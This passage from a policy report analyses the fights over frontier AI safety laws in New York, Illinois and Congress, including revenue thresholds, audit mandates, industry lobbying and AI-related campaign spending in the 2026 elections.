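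The civil rights argument had no comparable leverage behind it and did not produce a general law on biased software. It did make a gain in health care, where one of the bills Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 obliges companies that build software for clinical decisions to do what they reasonably can to limit any bias they know about or could foresee. His announcement listed the requirement under a heading about doctors making the final call.

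## Have the same arguments decided frontier AI laws outside California?

The startup argument helped reshape New York's frontier law but had little visible effect in Illinois. Both states now have laws that resemble SB 53 and put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Opponents kept making the startup argument after that threshold had excluded nearly all startups. In Washington, D.C., opponents used the same argument against state AI laws in general.

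### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it used spending on computing to determine which developers it covered, with a threshold of $100 million. A developer could not release a model if its own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

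Many of the opponents had also fought SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The AI Alliance, which speaks for open-source developers, warned that the bill would in effect block the release of open frontier models in the state, because developers would be liable for uses they couldn't control (AI Alliance).

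About 30 investors argued in a May 29, 2025, letter to New York's legislative leaders that mandatory audits would favor "established, large corporations over nimble, growing startups" (Empire Report, *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, 2025). They also wrote that New York City had more than 2,000 AI startups and that its AI companies had raised over $27 billion since 2019. That averages roughly $13.5 million per startup over about six years, for all expenses. A few companies had raised much more, but the typical New York startup was spending well under $100 million on computing.

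The American Innovators Network, a coalition set up by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, argued on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's entire life, "so every startup will eventually be covered". A running total does catch more companies than a limit on a single model, but a startup that spends $2 million a year on training would need 50 years to reach $100 million. The network also warned that the bill covered models costing only $5 million if a developer had distilled them from a larger system, meaning trained them on its output. By Transformer's account, the bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million, so a startup with one such model would still have been exempt.

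Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital ads. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, promised "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". Although the campaign was paid for and its organizer recruited its supporters, legislators could find out who was behind it. In June, City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz as a member of the network.

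Bores said he had sent early drafts to the top AI companies the bill would affect, and that some groups had engaged in detail. He complained that Californian venture capital firms had declined to suggest specific changes and then spent money to defeat the bill.

### What Hochul changed

In New York, a governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, and legislators enact them the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul's first proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors won back some provisions before she signed the act in December 2025. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

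| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |
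| Largest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new threshold and penalties. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office that oversees developers and is funded by fees on them.

The startup argument won amendments to New York's RAISE Act. In American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its director, Vanessa Day, thanked Hochul for changes that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech", but she objected to a growing patchwork of state rules "for small developers to navigate". Few small developers will have duties under the New York law. It does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements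 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A developer below $500 million has duties only if it trains a frontier model of its own.

As with SB 53, the revenue threshold mainly benefited well-funded laboratories with little revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which was thought to be doing large training runs without revenue. Route Fifty added that the old rule would have covered more Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue than American ones.

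Civil rights advocates may have played a larger part in New York than in California's fights over frontier AI bills. Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) reported that they backed the bills that industry wanted Hochul to veto. But it grouped RAISE with bills on health data and social media, so the advocates may have cared mostly about the other bills.

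### Illinois and the audits

Illinois legislators started with the $500 million threshold. Their bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California's legislators had dropped a similar rule from SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found no audit mandate in the New York law either. The rest of SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

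The opponents' best argument was about those audits rather than company size. NetChoice (2026) testified that there were no recognized auditing standards or certified auditors for frontier safety, yet a company could face penalties of up to $3 million. TechNet made much the same point. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. The first audits are narrow enough to make that plausible. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, said that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A company with a weak framework and a dangerous model could therefore pass.

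Trade groups still brought up small firms. The Consumer Technology Association told the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, that 80 percent of its members were small businesses and early-stage companies. NetChoice wrote in its veto request that startups would suffer "disproportionate harm from compliance burdens" that large companies could absorb. It didn't explain how a startup would become subject to those burdens, and a company that reaches $500 million in yearly revenue can afford an auditor.

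The amendments suggest that legislators were responding to people other than startup groups. Capitol News Illinois reported that changes to the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Another amendment made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law.

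### Does a revenue threshold end the small business argument?

One view is that exempting small firms helps frontier AI laws pass, because opponents can no longer point to a small firm with new duties. The Illinois votes and the network's thanks to Hochul support this view. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's support probably mattered as much in Illinois. Two other states had also already passed such laws, so voting yes was less risky for Illinois legislators than it had been in Sacramento in 2024.

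The other view is that opponents shift their objections to open models, investment and competition with China, which no exemption for small firms can address. The New York record complicates this. The investors and the AI Alliance were already making the first two arguments in 2025, when the bill still used a spending threshold, and those arguments outlasted the one about direct coverage.

The arguments also differ in quality. The worry about open models was reasonable while RAISE barred the release of unsafe models. Hochul's rewrite removed that ban, which addressed the worry more than the revenue threshold did. In Illinois, a critic quoted in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) still predicted that startups would lose the chance to adapt open models for lawyers and doctors. That could happen only if a large developer stopped publishing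 its models because it had to write a safety framework and hire an auditor, and nobody in these debates identified a developer that planned to stop.

NetChoice argued that investors would value a frontier company in Illinois less because they couldn't predict its compliance costs. A startup there could expect an audit if it succeeded, so the cost is real, but distant and small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Leaving Illinois wouldn't necessarily avoid the cost. New York's law, for example, applies to developers that make their models available in New York.

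The argument about China fits a revenue threshold worst. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI investors, says it opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). If Chinese developers usually have less revenue than their American rivals, a revenue threshold gives them lighter duties, and someone worried mainly about China should prefer the spending threshold that the Little Tech campaign fought in New York.

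### The federal campaign against state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. The provision would have blocked both kinds of bill that California was debating, regardless of whom they covered.

The small business case for preemption extends the fixed cost argument from the SB 1047 fight, because a startup that sells software in every state has to learn and follow every state's rules. The American Innovators Network said in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* that it would ask supporters in all 50 states to contact their senators so that startups could "have a chance to not only succeed but thrive".

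This is a fair argument about automated decision laws, which can reach any landlord or employer that buys a scoring program and might differ from state to state. It is weak for frontier laws. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold, impose similar duties, and don't cover a firm that only builds on somebody else's model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concluded that the three had effectively created a national compliance standard. The laws still differ, for example on audits and deadlines for reporting incidents, but these differences affect companies with large legal departments.

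Startups and the largest companies were on the same side here. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network, a coalition that describes its members as "unlike Big Tech," alongside Meta, Microsoft and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Senator Ted Cruz had led the push for the pause in the Senate.

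Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress to oppose the pause. The AFL-CIO and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argued that it would leave workers and people harmed by biased software without protection while Congress offered no replacement. Their objection was stronger than the one about a patchwork of state laws, because a pause without a federal law would have ended the patchwork only by removing the states' rules. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause.

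State sponsors mostly agreed that one federal law would be better, but Gounardes told Transformer that Congress couldn't "legislate its way out of a paper bag these days", and Bores said the best law was one that existed. Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests". OpenAI had by then taken a middle position. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its Global Affairs team, told Illinois senators that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that matching laws in the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel", according to Dougherty.

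The campaign for preemption continued in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had already started a $10 million advertising campaign for a uniform national approach (Gizmodo). It later paid influencers for TikTok and Instagram posts that didn't disclose the sponsorship, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), which drew on WIRED's reporting. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against these companies and its account is hostile, but paid posts that pass for an influencer's own opinion are astroturfing.

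### The money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), though not all of it went to one side. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

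| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one national law | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won one in Florida and many safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Anthropic staff | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
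| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The table's results and sums come from Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. Gage put spending on candidates at $44.4 million for the groups that favor regulation, more than the $27.9 million for the industry's light-regulation side. Another tracker puts the total a little higher, at $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Much of the money for regulation also came from the industry, though Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave millions to Public First's nonprofit on condition that it not be spent on elections.

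The most expensive fight was over Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. In the June primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation (Fortune (2026)).

After that the industry's committees grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI committees' spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Its only direct win over Public First was in Florida, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it supported, beat a Republican backed by the other side.

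Campaign spending in Florida was also only loosely tied to policy. Leading the Future helped fund a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor, according to Michigan Public. Public First ran ads for Donalds too, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, the policy Leading the Future most wanted (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)).

These results don't show what voters think of frontier laws. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans, so most of the ten might have lost anyway. Voters faced AI most directly through data centers, and they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI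 hadn't decided votes outside some local races.

The money may matter more for its effect on what legislators now fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about industry committees after November. He predicts a federal law early in 2027 with mandatory testing of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to act. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses to override his veto. Scott Wiener, who won San Francisco's House seat with Public First's support, will be one of the new members voting on it.
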